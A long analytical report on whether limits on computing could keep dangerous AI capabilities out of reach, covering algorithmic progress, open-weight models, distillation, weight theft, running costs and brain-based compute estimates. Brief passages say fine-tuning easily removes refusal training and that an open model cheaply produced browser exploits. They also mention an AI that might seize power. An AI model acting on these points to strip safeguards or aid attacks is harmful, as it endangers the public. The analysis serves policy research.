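An actor with little money may gain far less each year than the headline rates suggest. For training runs of 10¹⁶ operations, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed by only about 20-fold between 2012 and 2023, or 1.3-fold a year, which is slower than hardware improved. Developers whose runs grew with the frontier gained 2.1-fold a year. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) makes the same comparison using an earlier version of the Gundlach paper, which had higher totals. With training compute fixed at 10¹⁸ operations, the gain is 155-fold instead of 21,400-fold, and efficiency doubles every 13 months instead of every 7.

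But at the price of the nanochat run, 10¹⁶ operations would cost less than two cents, and the 1.3 × 10²² operations of a notable model in 2023 would cost about $22,000. A small company, and even some hobbyists, can therefore already train at a scale where the Transformer's advantage is very large. Because of scale dependence, they mainly miss out on newer methods that help only in training runs they cannot afford.

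It also affects how the cost of a fixed capability falls. If a dangerous capability took 10²⁶ operations today and someone discovered a method as superior to the Transformer as the Transformer was to the LSTM, the new method would need about 4,400 times less computing, provided the formula above held at that scale. A second such discovery would start from a much smaller run and cut the computing only about 420-fold, and a third would cut it about 80-fold. The yearly cuts would shrink, as they must if premise 2 is false, but the run would still cost only about $90 after the second discovery. How often such discoveries occur matters more, and the reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues includes only one new architecture of this kind in eleven years.

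Other evidence suggests that small runs have improved faster than 1.3-fold a year. Cunningham and colleagues state that better algorithms cut the training time needed to reach GPT-2's loss 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. The number of operations probably fell by less, because training time also falls when programmers make better use of the same chips. In the nanochat comparison, chip-hours fell only 221-fold over about the same period, partly because of faster chips. Even a much smaller reduction would exceed 1.3-fold a year. Progress may have been faster here because so many enthusiasts have worked on this one target.

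Better training data may especially help small developers. Beren Millidge, in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, argues that much of what people call algorithmic progress is just the improvement that computing doesn't explain, and that most of it comes from better data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this with small models. They compared the gains from changes in model design since GPT-2 with the gains from replacing GPT-2's web pages with the large, carefully filtered collections of 2025. On a naive reading, most of the progress came from the data. Anyone can download some of these collections. According to a study that Forethought cites, filtering helps small training runs but eventually harms very large ones, which benefit more from extra text. If so, the gain from filtering shrinks with scale, while the gain from the Transformer grows.

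Other recent methods may help less at small scale. Forethought cites two studies of models that use only part of their network for each word. One found a 7-fold gain at 10²² operations and the other a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰, but both found that the gain grows with scale, whereas Gundlach and colleagues assumed a constant 2-fold gain. Training a model to reason also seems to work poorly in small models, since the model must sometimes succeed before a developer can reward it. Nobody has yet measured how the gain from reasoning training depends on training compute.

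### Research under a limit on computing

If the largest gains appear only in large training runs, a limit on computing would also make them harder to find. Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes research by his University of Chicago group, which found that the improvements that help most at scale take the most computing to discover and test.

Cunningham and colleagues accept that past progress favoured large runs, and illustrate the consequence with an extreme case:

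ability = min(A, T) × T

Here A is the quality of the available algorithms and T is training compute. If T is fixed, better algorithms raise ability only until A equals T, when ability reaches its maximum of T². If AI worked this way, it would reassure anyone who wanted to limit AI by limiting computing.

But they also reply that developers may have found methods suited to large runs because those developers expected their computing budgets to keep growing. A company that plans to use ten times as much computing next year has little reason to spend its researchers' time on small models. A lasting limit on computing would change its incentives, and researchers might keep getting better at small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Economists call this directed technical change.

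The reply is plausible, though Cunningham and colleagues have no estimate of how large the effect would be. The work on GPT-2 shows that researchers can put a lot of effort into improving a small model and that the effort produces results. But researchers also had good reasons to look for improvements to small runs in 2012, when every run was small by today's standards, and the largest improvement they found turned out to help large runs more. The low rates for small runs come from a period when the best-funded researchers were working on something else, so it would be unwise to assume that those rates would persist for decades under a treaty.

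### AI that does AI research

AI systems now do some of the work of AI research, and could thereby speed up the fall in the computing that later systems need. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this process could sustain itself, which would mean that progress keeps accelerating even if the number of researchers and the supply of chips stay constant. In their model it happens when

return on research × effect of ability on research × effect of efficiency on ability > 1

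The return on research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They put it at 1, since efficiency and effort both seem to triple each year. They measure ability in points on an Epoch AI index. A model gains about 6.5 points when its algorithmic efficiency rises by a factor of e (about 2.7), so the third term is 6.5. Each additional point would then have to make AI research about 15% more productive, since 1 / 6.5 is about 0.15.

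The actual figure seems to be lower. Staff at Anthropic reported that its AI model Claude made them about four times as productive. Anthropic's models had gained 16 points since February 2025, when the company launched its coding agent, so the reported gain is about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff very likely overestimated. If productivity only doubled, the figure would be about 4%.

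This result is fragile, however, because it relies on the threefold estimate of algorithmic progress. If efficiency for the whole training process grows 10-fold a year and research effort still only triples, the return on research is about 2.1, and the threshold falls from 15% to about 7%, which is below the 9%. Even below the threshold, AI can speed up research as long as companies keep adding staff and chips.

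Recent evidence suggests that AI's contribution is growing. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* (2026) reports that on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, contributors to OpenAI's coding tool Codex merged code that would have taken very high effort. The figure was 2% a year earlier. Anthropic tested whether its models could make better research decisions than its researchers. Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for models from 2025. The companies' own figures may make their products look better than they are, and more code or better decisions do not necessarily mean that training needs less computing.

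METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measured the effect on training more directly by having AI agents try to speed up the training of a small language model. Human contributors to this task spend about $2,500 worth of labour for each 1% improvement. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but progress almost stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. They seem to have run out of easy ideas without finding the harder ones that people eventually find.

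AI may also speed up some parts of research and leave others as slow as before. Suppose training consists of two steps that each use half the computing. If AI cuts one of them to almost nothing, the total still falls by only about half. Experiments are another likely constraint, because they use a great deal of computing. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research computing in 2024 on work other than final training runs. A shortage of training data could slow progress too, though Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that it would not stop an acceleration.

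These constraints matter less for small training runs, which take little computing to repeat and are quick to check. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with problems of that kind. If they are right, and agents get past the plateau that METR found, automated research could make small models more efficient sooner than large ones, and a limit on computing would slow that research less.

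## Getting a capability without paying to train it

Only the first developer of a model has to pay for its training. Training produces a file of parameters, which people in the field also call weights, and anyone with a copy of that file can run the model. For that person,

cost of the capability = cost of adapting the model + number of uses × cost per use

Downloading a model can be far cheaper than training it. Epoch AI estimates that it took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train Kimi K2.5, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026. At the nanochat run's price per operation, that would cost about $10 million. Moonshot published the weights, so anyone could download them for free. If the cost of training such a model fell tenfold a year, close to the likely rate of catch-up progress, it would take five years to fall from $10 million to $100.

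### Downloading, adapting, copying and stealing

The easiest way to get a capability is to download an open-weight model, whose trained parameters (weights) are published for anyone to run. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, describes the advantages in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). Users can run these models privately and adapt them to their own work, and no supplier can change or withdraw them. Criminals get the same advantages. The developer of a closed model controls access, so it can watch for misuse, ban users and improve the safeguards. Once a developer has published the weights, it can do none of this for the copies that other people hold.

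Someone who has the weights can also fine-tune the model, or train it further on examples of a particular task. This usually takes far less computing power than training from scratch because the model already has most of the knowledge it needs. Fine-tuning can add abilities, and AISI notes that the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests is often easy to reverse.

Released weights may also have a lot of room for improvement. Z.ai, another Chinese company, released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and announced a better version, GLM-5.3, in August. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes the company's statement that both use the same base model and that "every gain comes from post-training". Any company or government with similar resources could do the same with weights it had downloaded. A typical criminal group has less money and expertise than Z.ai, so this example does not show what such a group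 could achieve.

Distillation means training a cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one. It requires only the stronger model's answers, so it works on closed models if their developers sell access. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek used answers from its R1 model to train a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. In Epoch AI's data, the distilled model scored 62% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, whereas Alibaba's version had scored 47% four months earlier. By May, a similar model with 8 billion parameters scored 61%.

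However, a distilled model may not acquire all of the stronger model's abilities. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested how well Moonshot's later Kimi K3 could exploit flaws in the Chrome browser. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but did much worse than the leading American models, and suggests distillation as a possible reason. Distillation could have this effect if the stronger models' developers block answers about hacking, because a model trained on the remaining answers would see few examples of it. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

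An employee or an intruder could also steal the weights of a closed model. At one byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. The cost of stealing a model depends on the developer's security and has little to do with the cost of training, except that a more expensive model is a more attractive target. A thief can take the newest model, even one its developer considers too dangerous to release. A government that stole one would probably keep it secret, but a criminal might sell copies. A settlement that allowed a few supervised companies to keep dangerous models would therefore rely heavily on those companies' security.

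### How far open models trail closed ones

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It compared them on its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. For each day, it found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better than the best open model available that day. This test is lenient, and the average lag rises to six months if the open model has to score higher outright.

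Over the same period, the average gap in ability was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out eight months apart. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a different index and found that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier.

These figures probably understate the lag. Developers of open models seem to tune them more heavily for public benchmarks, and closed developers sometimes hold back their best models. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, finds that the lag is almost twice as long on private benchmarks as on public ones. Private tests may exaggerate it, though, because testers often run open models through outside companies whose versions may perform worse.

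AISI's July analysis covers only cyber tasks. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older, in a simulated attack on a company network with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The lag was therefore 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. AISI warns against inferring anything about other capabilities from these results.

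AISI also declined to predict whether open models would match Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models from April 2026 that were unusually large advances in hacking. Later results suggest that open models had not matched them by the autumn. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an October finding that GLM-5.3, the best open model on Epoch's cyber index, scored where closed models had been 6 to 7 months earlier. Counting back from its August release gives January or February, before the April models came out. CAISI likewise judged GLM-5.2 to be "significantly less capable" at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models. So an open model can be only a few months behind and still be much weaker if closed models improved a lot during those months.

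### Frontier ability on a gaming card

Most of the leading open models are too large for a home computer, but smaller models later reach similar performance. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best models able to run on a single high-end gaming card, Nvidia's RTX 5090, which then cost less than $2,500, matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. The lag was 6.3 months on one general index, 7.4 months on GPQA-Diamond and 12.4 months on LM Arena, a site that ranks models by users' preferences.

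The RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes of memory, which limits the size of the model it can hold. The model's working memory of the current text takes up about 7 gigabytes. After some further overhead, there is room for about 40 billion parameters at roughly 4 bits each. If the model reasons at length before answering, its working memory can grow to about 16 gigabytes, which leaves room for only about 25 billion parameters unless the user compresses that memory too.

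Epoch AI has not published a newer estimate, but its index can be used to make a rough update. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, a 35-billion-parameter model released in February 2026, scored 144.9 on it. Among closed models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 142.0 in February 2025 and OpenAI's o3 scored 147.3 that April. The frontier therefore passed 144.9 about 10 to 12 months before Qwen 3.5 Flash appeared.

"About a year" is still a reasonable estimate of the lag for early 2026. The index does not show that the lag has grown, because it combines different tests from those in the 2025 estimate. The confidence interval for Qwen 3.5 Flash is also wide, from 141 to 151, which covers most of the frontier's progress during 2025. The score is for a version that Alibaba hosts, and a copy compressed to fit a gaming card might do somewhat worse.

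### The price of running a fixed ability

People who rent access to a model usually pay by the token, a fragment of text that the model reads or writes. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price per token at a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. The speed of the decline varied greatly with the task and the level of performance.

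A low price per token can be misleading because newer models often use many more tokens to answer the same question. *The Price of Progress*, by Gundlach and colleagues, corrects for this by multiplying each model's token prices by the number of tokens it used to complete a benchmark. In its data, which run from April 2024 to November 2025, the price of a fixed score fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA-Diamond and 11.7-fold on a set of competition mathematics problems. The estimate for a programming benchmark was 4.7-fold, but it rests on too few models to rule out no decline. The price fell fastest for high scores. On GPQA-Diamond, it fell 31-fold a year for the highest group of scores and 1.7-fold for the lowest.

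Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, measured the whole market instead of the cheapest models. He collected 21,024 posted prices and used a regression of roughly the form

log(price per token) = month effect + b × capability

The month effect measures how prices change when capability is held constant. These prices fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. All of the fall came from new models that offered more capability at similar prices, since companies rarely cut the prices of existing models. These prices did not fall in the first seven months of 2026, when the rent for AI chips was rising.

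Zhu's data do not show that the price per completed task has fallen, but they are only weak evidence that it hasn't. His token counts come from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, which he also had to apply to earlier months. The data include only 14 of the 87 models on the cost frontier in a study by Emberson and Roodman (2026), which found a 13-fold fall per year. Zhu accepts that he cannot test their result.

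| Estimate | What it tracks | Yearly fall in price |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Cheapest models at a fixed score, per token | 9- to 900-fold, as Zhu summarises it |
| Emberson and Roodman | Cost of completing tasks since 2023 | About 13-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cheapest models at a fixed score, per benchmark run | 5- to 10-fold |
| Zhu | Whole market, per token | 1.7-fold (1.1 to 2.4) |
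| Zhu | Whole market, per completed task | None established |

The estimates by Gundlach and colleagues and by Emberson and Roodman are more relevant to premise 1 than Zhu's index, which would suit a government statistician measuring what AI services cost in general. Someone planning to misuse AI can choose the cheapest model that is good enough, and pays for a finished task. But some of the fall in prices came from companies cutting their profit margins, which doesn't help people who run a model on their own hardware. For open-weight models, where margins are small, Gundlach and colleagues found that prices fell about 4.6-fold a year on both science and mathematics. That is probably the best guide to what a downloader saves, though progress may have slowed in 2026.

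In AISI's tests on cyber tasks that both models solved every time, Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In a similar comparison, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro cost $0.28. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, and the gap partly reflects what closed developers can charge.

### Paying for the best performance

Someone who has a model may still be unable to afford its best performance. Many of the strongest results of 2025 and 2026 came from models that reason at length or work on a task for hours. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the record-holding model on their benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year, even as the cost of reaching any given score fell. In an extreme case from late 2024, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles.

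The share of progress that depends on this spending varies by task. On GPQA-Diamond, scores improved about half as fast once Gundlach and colleagues held the cost of running the benchmark constant. Holding cost constant made much less difference on the mathematics and programming benchmarks. One possible reason they give is that better training improved those skills without making each answer more expensive.

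A person with downloaded weights and one gaming card therefore has a weaker tool than a company running the same model on thousands of chips. The card may produce the same answer eventually, but it cannot run many long attempts at once. More computing power does not always help. In AISI's simulated network attack, each model could use up to 100 million tokens, but GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 only until the eleventh step and then stalled.

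These costs are still small compared with the cost of training. A full run of that attack cost about $85 with either Claude model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, although V4-Pro got less far. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. It did so for six releases at roughly $1,000 each, which many criminals could afford.

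High running costs would protect the public better if a dangerous task needed millions of dollars of computing each time, but that protection would also shrink as prices fell. If the price of a given level of ability fell 4.6-fold a year, a task that costs $1 million today would cost $1,000 in about four and a half years. Running costs also limit large campaigns more than single attacks. A thousand attacks at $1,000 each would cost $1 million, but someone who needs only one successful attack may have to pay for only a few.

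### Sudden falls in cost

A government that plans for a smooth decline in training costs may have much less time than it expects. Suppose a dangerous model costs $100 million to train and the cost falls tenfold a year. A group with $100,000 would have to wait three years to train its own. But if an equally capable open model appears after 4 to 7 months, the group can download it when training one would still cost between $26 million and $46 million.

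The present lag could change, however, because it comes from a period when companies were largely free to publish their models. A government can forbid a company to publish a model, whereas falling chip prices result from the work of a whole industry. As long as few companies can train a dangerous model, enforcing such a ban might be much easier than limiting everyone's access to computing. Enforcement would become harder as training costs fell and more companies could train such models, because a single release anywhere would be enough to defeat the ban.

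Governments do not currently treat releases this way. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that a voluntary White House framework for reviewing the cyber risks of certain closed models does not yet cover open ones.

Nobody can recall a model once its weights are released. The developer can take down the original file, and a court can order websites to remove their copies, but neither can find every copy on private computers. People can keep fine-tuning those copies, and better chips and software will make them cheaper to run. The cost of obtaining a dangerous capability can therefore drop suddenly at any time during a settlement, whether a company or a thief publishes the weights. An agreement signed afterwards could prevent the release of stronger models, but its signatories would have to assume that the released one remains available.

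## The least computing that dangerous AI could need

Premise 2 denies that there is a floor under the cost of a dangerous capability above what many actors can afford. For anyone who trains a system instead of copying one,

lowest possible cost = fewest operations that any method needs × lowest cost per operation

The physics of chips and the price of electricity roughly limit how far the cost per operation can fall. The number of operations a dangerous AI would need depends on algorithms that nobody has discovered yet, so researchers have mostly estimated it from the human brain.

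### Bounds, existence proofs and forecasts

A lower bound is a proof that no method can do a task with less than some amount of computing. An existence proof is an example of something that does the task with a known amount, which shows that this amount is enough, though less might be enough too. A forecast is a guess about how much computing people will need with the methods they find. Refuting premise 2 would require proving a lower bound higher than most actors can afford, while an existence proof at an affordable level would be enough to confirm it.

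Some lower bounds are easy to prove, but they are tiny. Yudkowsky once said that a superintelligence could probably run a mind as capable and fast as a human's on a 286, an Intel chip from 1982. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes relays a good objection. Anything that watches video must do at least a few operations on every pixel of every frame, which is already more than a 286 can manage. Any modern phone easily exceeds that bound, though. Likewise, a system that must know 10 gigabytes of incompressible facts needs 10 gigabytes of storage, and its training must at least write them all down, which a laptop can do in under a minute.

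The curves that relate a model's loss to its training compute give the least computing that a particular method needs for a particular performance, but another method may need far less. On the curves that Gundlach and colleagues fitted, an LSTM needs about 10¹⁹ operations to reach a loss of 4.0, and a modern Transformer needs about 2 × 10¹⁷. A regulator who took the LSTM's requirement for a general minimum in 2016 would have set it about 50 times too high. Similar curves for model size and training data are also specific to a method.

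*Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?* compares hardware limits to nuclear criticality safety, the discipline engineers use to work out how much uranium they can safely put in one place. No such discipline exists for computers. According to the post, a single Commodore 64, a home computer from the 1980s, is almost certainly safe, and any of the world's ten largest supercomputers could almost certainly run an extremely powerful AI. Nobody appears to have proved anything that narrows this range enough to help a government.

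### Converting the brain into operations per second

The human brain shows that about 20 watts is enough power for everything humans can do. It is hard to estimate how many FLOP/s would match the brain. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and considered four methods in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020).

The method he trusts most adds up the arithmetic needed to imitate the signals between brain cells. Neurons send each other electrical pulses called spikes, which pass from one neuron to the next at junctions called synapses. Each neuron probably spikes between once a second and once every ten seconds, so

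10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses × 0.1 to 1 spikes per second = 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ arrivals per second

If it takes 1 to 100 FLOP to work out the effect of each signal's arrival at a synapse, the brain needs 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. In his summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), Carlsmith also allows 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron to work out whether each of about 10¹¹ neurons fires, which gives the same range. He thinks learning probably fits within that range too. The brain has many other kinds of signal, but most are slower, less precise or rarer, so he expects them to add little.

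Another method estimates the computing done by a part of the brain that computers can partly imitate, then scales up to the whole brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the retina does the equivalent of 10⁹ calculations a second, which implies 10¹² to 10¹⁵ for the whole brain. Newer neural networks that predict the retina's output imply 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰. The two ranges do not overlap, and Carlsmith gives this method less weight.

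The brain's energy use puts an upper limit on how much it can compute. If every operation erases at least one bit, Landauer's principle allows at most about 7 × 10²¹ operations a second on 20 watts at body temperature. The true figure is probably far lower, because the brain uses much of its energy for things other than computing. Byrnes gives the example of a spike travelling along a nerve fibre, which uses energy all the way but only moves information. Carlsmith's remaining method, which he discusses only briefly, uses the amount of communication inside the brain.

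He concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain, given the right software, and that there is less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed. He compares his method to counting the bricks in an old bridge. If the bridge has 100,000 bricks, that many are enough to span the river, but a better design might use fewer. His estimate is weaker evidence than a working example would be, because nobody has yet written the software.

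One neural network that imitates a single neuron in detail takes so much computing that a whole brain built this way might need 10²¹ FLOP/s, which supports a higher figure. The arguments for lower figures are that imitating a machine's parts can take far more computing than doing the machine's job, and that neurons are noisy and partly redundant. Carlsmith finds the arguments for lower figures stronger, but warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low figures, and that his estimates assume the computer has all the memory it needs.

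### The case for a single gaming card

Byrnes argues that 10¹⁴ FLOP/s is a "very conservative upper bound" on the computing needed to run an AI that does science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card from 2022, performs 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. In January 2023 he gave a 75% chance that one PC with this card would be enough, assuming researchers had already spent about three years refining the method.

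He starts with Carlsmith's count but favours the low ends of the ranges and allows only 1 FLOP per arriving spike, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. He would then cut this by perhaps another factor of 100, because a programmer who understood the brain's learning method could write it directly for a chip instead of simulating neurons. A laptop can multiply two numbers in a few steps, but would take far longer to do it by simulating every transistor of a pocket calculator. He also cites the Super Nintendo, which ran at about 3 megahertz. A nearly perfect imitation of it struggled on a 3-gigahertz PC, though PCs in the 1990s ran slightly imperfect imitations at 25 megahertz.

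The factor of 100 is a guess, and Byrnes admits he gives no justification for it. Programmers could save so much on the console because they knew exactly what it was supposed to do, but nobody understands the brain's cortex that well.

Memory may be a bigger problem than arithmetic. Byrnes first estimated that an adult brain stores no more than about 10 gigabytes of information, which would fit in the card's 24 gigabytes of memory. He raised this to 100 gigabytes, which would not fit, after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books. Even if it did fit, the card can read only 1,000 gigabytes a second, so it could go through all that information ten times a second instead of a hundred. Byrnes stands by his original probabilities, partly because people seem to use only a small part of what they know at any moment.

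In the discussion under *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, one reader argues that a model with 10¹⁴ synapses would need about 100 such cards, because a card cannot fetch data fast enough to keep its arithmetic units busy. Another, a computer engineer, calculates that the synapse strengths would take up 68 terabytes, requiring 960 of Nvidia's A100 data-centre chips in a system costing perhaps $50 million. *Injecting some numbers into the AGI debate* (2022) considered how far language models might have to grow and suggested a similar size, 10 to 100 trillion parameters, with great uncertainty. Byrnes replies that a program need not store a number for every synapse, because the brain may use many synapses to do what a chip can do with one stored value.

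Nobody can settle this without knowing the algorithm. But $50 million is not much of a barrier, since many companies could pay it today and hardware keeps getting cheaper. The highest of these figures, 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, was the median guess of 108 forecasters on the website Metaculus in early 2023 for the computing needed five years after someone first builds a human-level AI. Supplying it would take about 750 H100s running at 40% of their peak speed.

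### From a lifetime of learning to a training run

Running a brain-like system is useful only to someone who has already trained it. In a 2020 draft report, Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's, tried to estimate how much computing it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Epoch AI explains that Cotra treated computing as the main bottleneck, so a forecast of computing power could serve as a forecast of AI. Cotra based the estimate on biological quantities, which the report calls "biological anchors".

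The lifetime anchor counts what a brain does while a person grows up and learns. At Carlsmith's central figure, over 30 years, this is

10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 9.5 × 10⁸ seconds ≈ 10²⁴ FLOP

An H100 has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and large training runs might achieve 40% of that. At that rate, one chip would take about 75 years to do the lifetime's computation, and 16 chips would take a little under five. MIRI has proposed banning training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and letting people own no more than 16 H100s without supervision, so a method that learned as efficiently as a human could stay just within both limits.

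The computing would cost $1.3 million at $2 per chip-hour, a normal price before the 2026 shortage. It would cost $1.8 million at the $2.74 renters paid in October 2026, and $3 million at Nebius's list price.

Nobody knows a method that learns as efficiently as a child, so this calculation is not a forecast. It also leaves out the hundreds of millions of years of evolution that produced the brain a child starts with. Cotra allowed for human inventions often being less efficient than their natural counterparts. Her median for the lifetime anchor was about 10²⁸ FLOP, and she gave the anchor a weight of only 5%.

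Most of her weight went to anchors that combine a model roughly the size of the brain with the amount of training that neural networks seem to need:

training compute = FLOP/s to run the model × seconds per example × number of examples

An example lasts as long as the model must act before its performance can be measured. This could be a second for predicting a word, or several years for running a company. These anchors give much higher totals than an estimate based on a human lifetime, but they assume that future systems will need examples in roughly the same way as neural networks did in 2020.

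The evolution anchor counts the computing done by the nervous systems of all our ancestors and their contemporaries, which Cotra put at about 10⁴¹ FLOP. Some readers have treated this as a safe upper bound because evolution produced human intelligence, but *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* points out that repeating evolution would also require simulating the animals' environment, which might take far more computing. Engineers, however, do not have to search as blindly as evolution did.

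The evolution anchor has a more basic problem when applied to premise 2, because it estimates how hard it is to find a good learning method for the first time. Once someone has published such a method, everyone else can use it without repeating the search. Even if the discovery took 10⁴¹ operations, later developers would need only enough computing to use the method, which might be close to the lifetime figure.

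Byrnes expects dangerous AI to need very little computing. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he guesses that a single gaming card could be enough even to train a human-level system from scratch. He believes that large language models are the wrong kind of algorithm, and that the cortex, made up of about 100 million similar units, shows that a simpler and more powerful one exists. If he is right, tens of thousands of actors could train such a system once the method was known, and monitoring large data centres would achieve little.

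His guess about training depends heavily on the extra factor of 100. Twenty years of learning at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s would take an RTX 4090 about 24 years even at full speed. If the method needed 100 times less computing, the same card would take about three months.

There is also some evidence that training needs more computing than this. Raising a person for 20 years takes about 20 times as much brain activity as a year of that person's work. For language models, Byrnes cites an estimate that training takes several hundred million times as much computing as the equivalent year of work. One explanation is that brains are far too large for the amount of data they see. If the Chinchilla rule for balancing model size against data applied to brains, a human would ideally learn for millions of years. Byrnes doubts that the rule applies to a different learning method. But if it does, a system the size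 of the brain would need far more than one lifetime of experience to make full use of its size.

### Why the minimum may be lower than the brain

Forethought argues that even human learning is far from optimal. People spend only a small part of their lives studying, their lessons could be much better, and evolution had to build a brain that fits in a skull and grows from an embryo. It roughly estimates that these factors leave room for another 10⁴- to 10¹²-fold improvement in training efficiency. Starting from 10²⁴ FLOP, that would put the minimum between 10¹² and 10²⁰ FLOP. The upper figure is about twice the compute used in the nanochat run that cost $73.

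The lower figure is hard to believe. If the system had to learn even 10 gigabytes of information, 10¹² operations would allow only about 12 for each bit, including the work of finding out which bits were worth keeping. Critics also object that better schooling cannot save that much computing, because young children spend years learning how the physical world works, even though evolution has already made them good at it. The estimate is best read as a reason not to assume that dangerous AI needs at least as much computing as the brain.

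*Brain Efficiency* examines whether the brain is close to the physical limits on energy use. If the brain is a million times less efficient than those limits allow, computers could keep improving by about that factor after they match it. But the post does not directly address how well the brain's learned algorithms suit important tasks. A brain could be close to the physical limits and still take far more steps than necessary to design a machine or find a flaw in a program.

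A dangerous system may not need most human abilities. Byrnes estimates that a program that plays chess far better than any human has fewer than 50 million parameters, whereas a honeybee has perhaps a billion synapses. Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius* notes that the honeybee, with a brain of about a milligram, navigates mazes about as well as some mammals. Byrnes also quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who finds it conceivable that a system only as smart as a crow, but designed for science, could outcompete humans at it. Chess shows that how hard people find a task is a poor measure of how much computing it requires. But it is probably a poor guide to science, because its rules are simple and a program can play itself millions of times.

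Small language models from 2025 and 2026 provide more direct evidence. At 4 bits per parameter, the distilled model with 8 billion parameters would take up about 4 gigabytes, and Qwen 3.5 Flash about 18. A fairly small model can therefore hold abilities that people first saw only in much larger ones. This does not show that someone could train such a model from scratch with little computing, since distillation requires a larger model first.

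GLM-5.3's cheap attacks on Firefox show that at least one dangerous skill already needs little computing. Better defences might make such attacks useless, but no future discovery about the minimum computing needed can make them unaffordable again.

### Why the minimum may be higher

Some tasks require information that an AI cannot get by thinking alone. An AI with any realistic amount of computing cannot deduce from physics alone how a new virus will behave in a human body, so someone has to do experiments. An AI that plans to run a business or seize power must also learn how particular people and institutions behave. If such information is scarce, the shortage would limit even a perfect learning algorithm.

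This could make a dangerous capability much more expensive to develop, but controls that depend on scarce chips would still fail. A government would have to control access to laboratories instead. Published results and leaked data would also help every later developer.

A buyer has to pay for memory and bandwidth as well as arithmetic. If human-level AI needed 100 terabytes of fast memory, it could not run on a few gaming cards, and the memory shortage of 2026 would make it even more expensive. But at most a few thousand current chips would hold that much, and memory gets cheaper over the long run.

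### Which minimum would protect a settlement

The table converts several possible minimums into money. The third column uses October's rental price of $2.74 an hour. The last column assumes hardware is free and 207 times as energy-efficient as the H100, so it counts only the cost of electricity. Neither column includes the cost of staff, data or failed experiments.

| If training needs at least | Where the figure comes from | Cost in October 2026 | Lowest cost with ordinary chips |
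|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | 30 years at 10¹³ FLOP/s | $18,000 | $2–6 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 30 years at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | $1.8 million | $200–600 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 30 years at 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | $180 million | $20,000–60,000 |
| 10²⁸ FLOP | Cotra's median for the lifetime anchor | $19 billion | $2–6 million |
| 10³⁰ FLOP | 30 years at 10²¹ FLOP/s | $1.8 trillion | $200–600 million |
| 10⁴¹ FLOP | Evolution anchor | $2 × 10²³ | More than $10¹⁹ |

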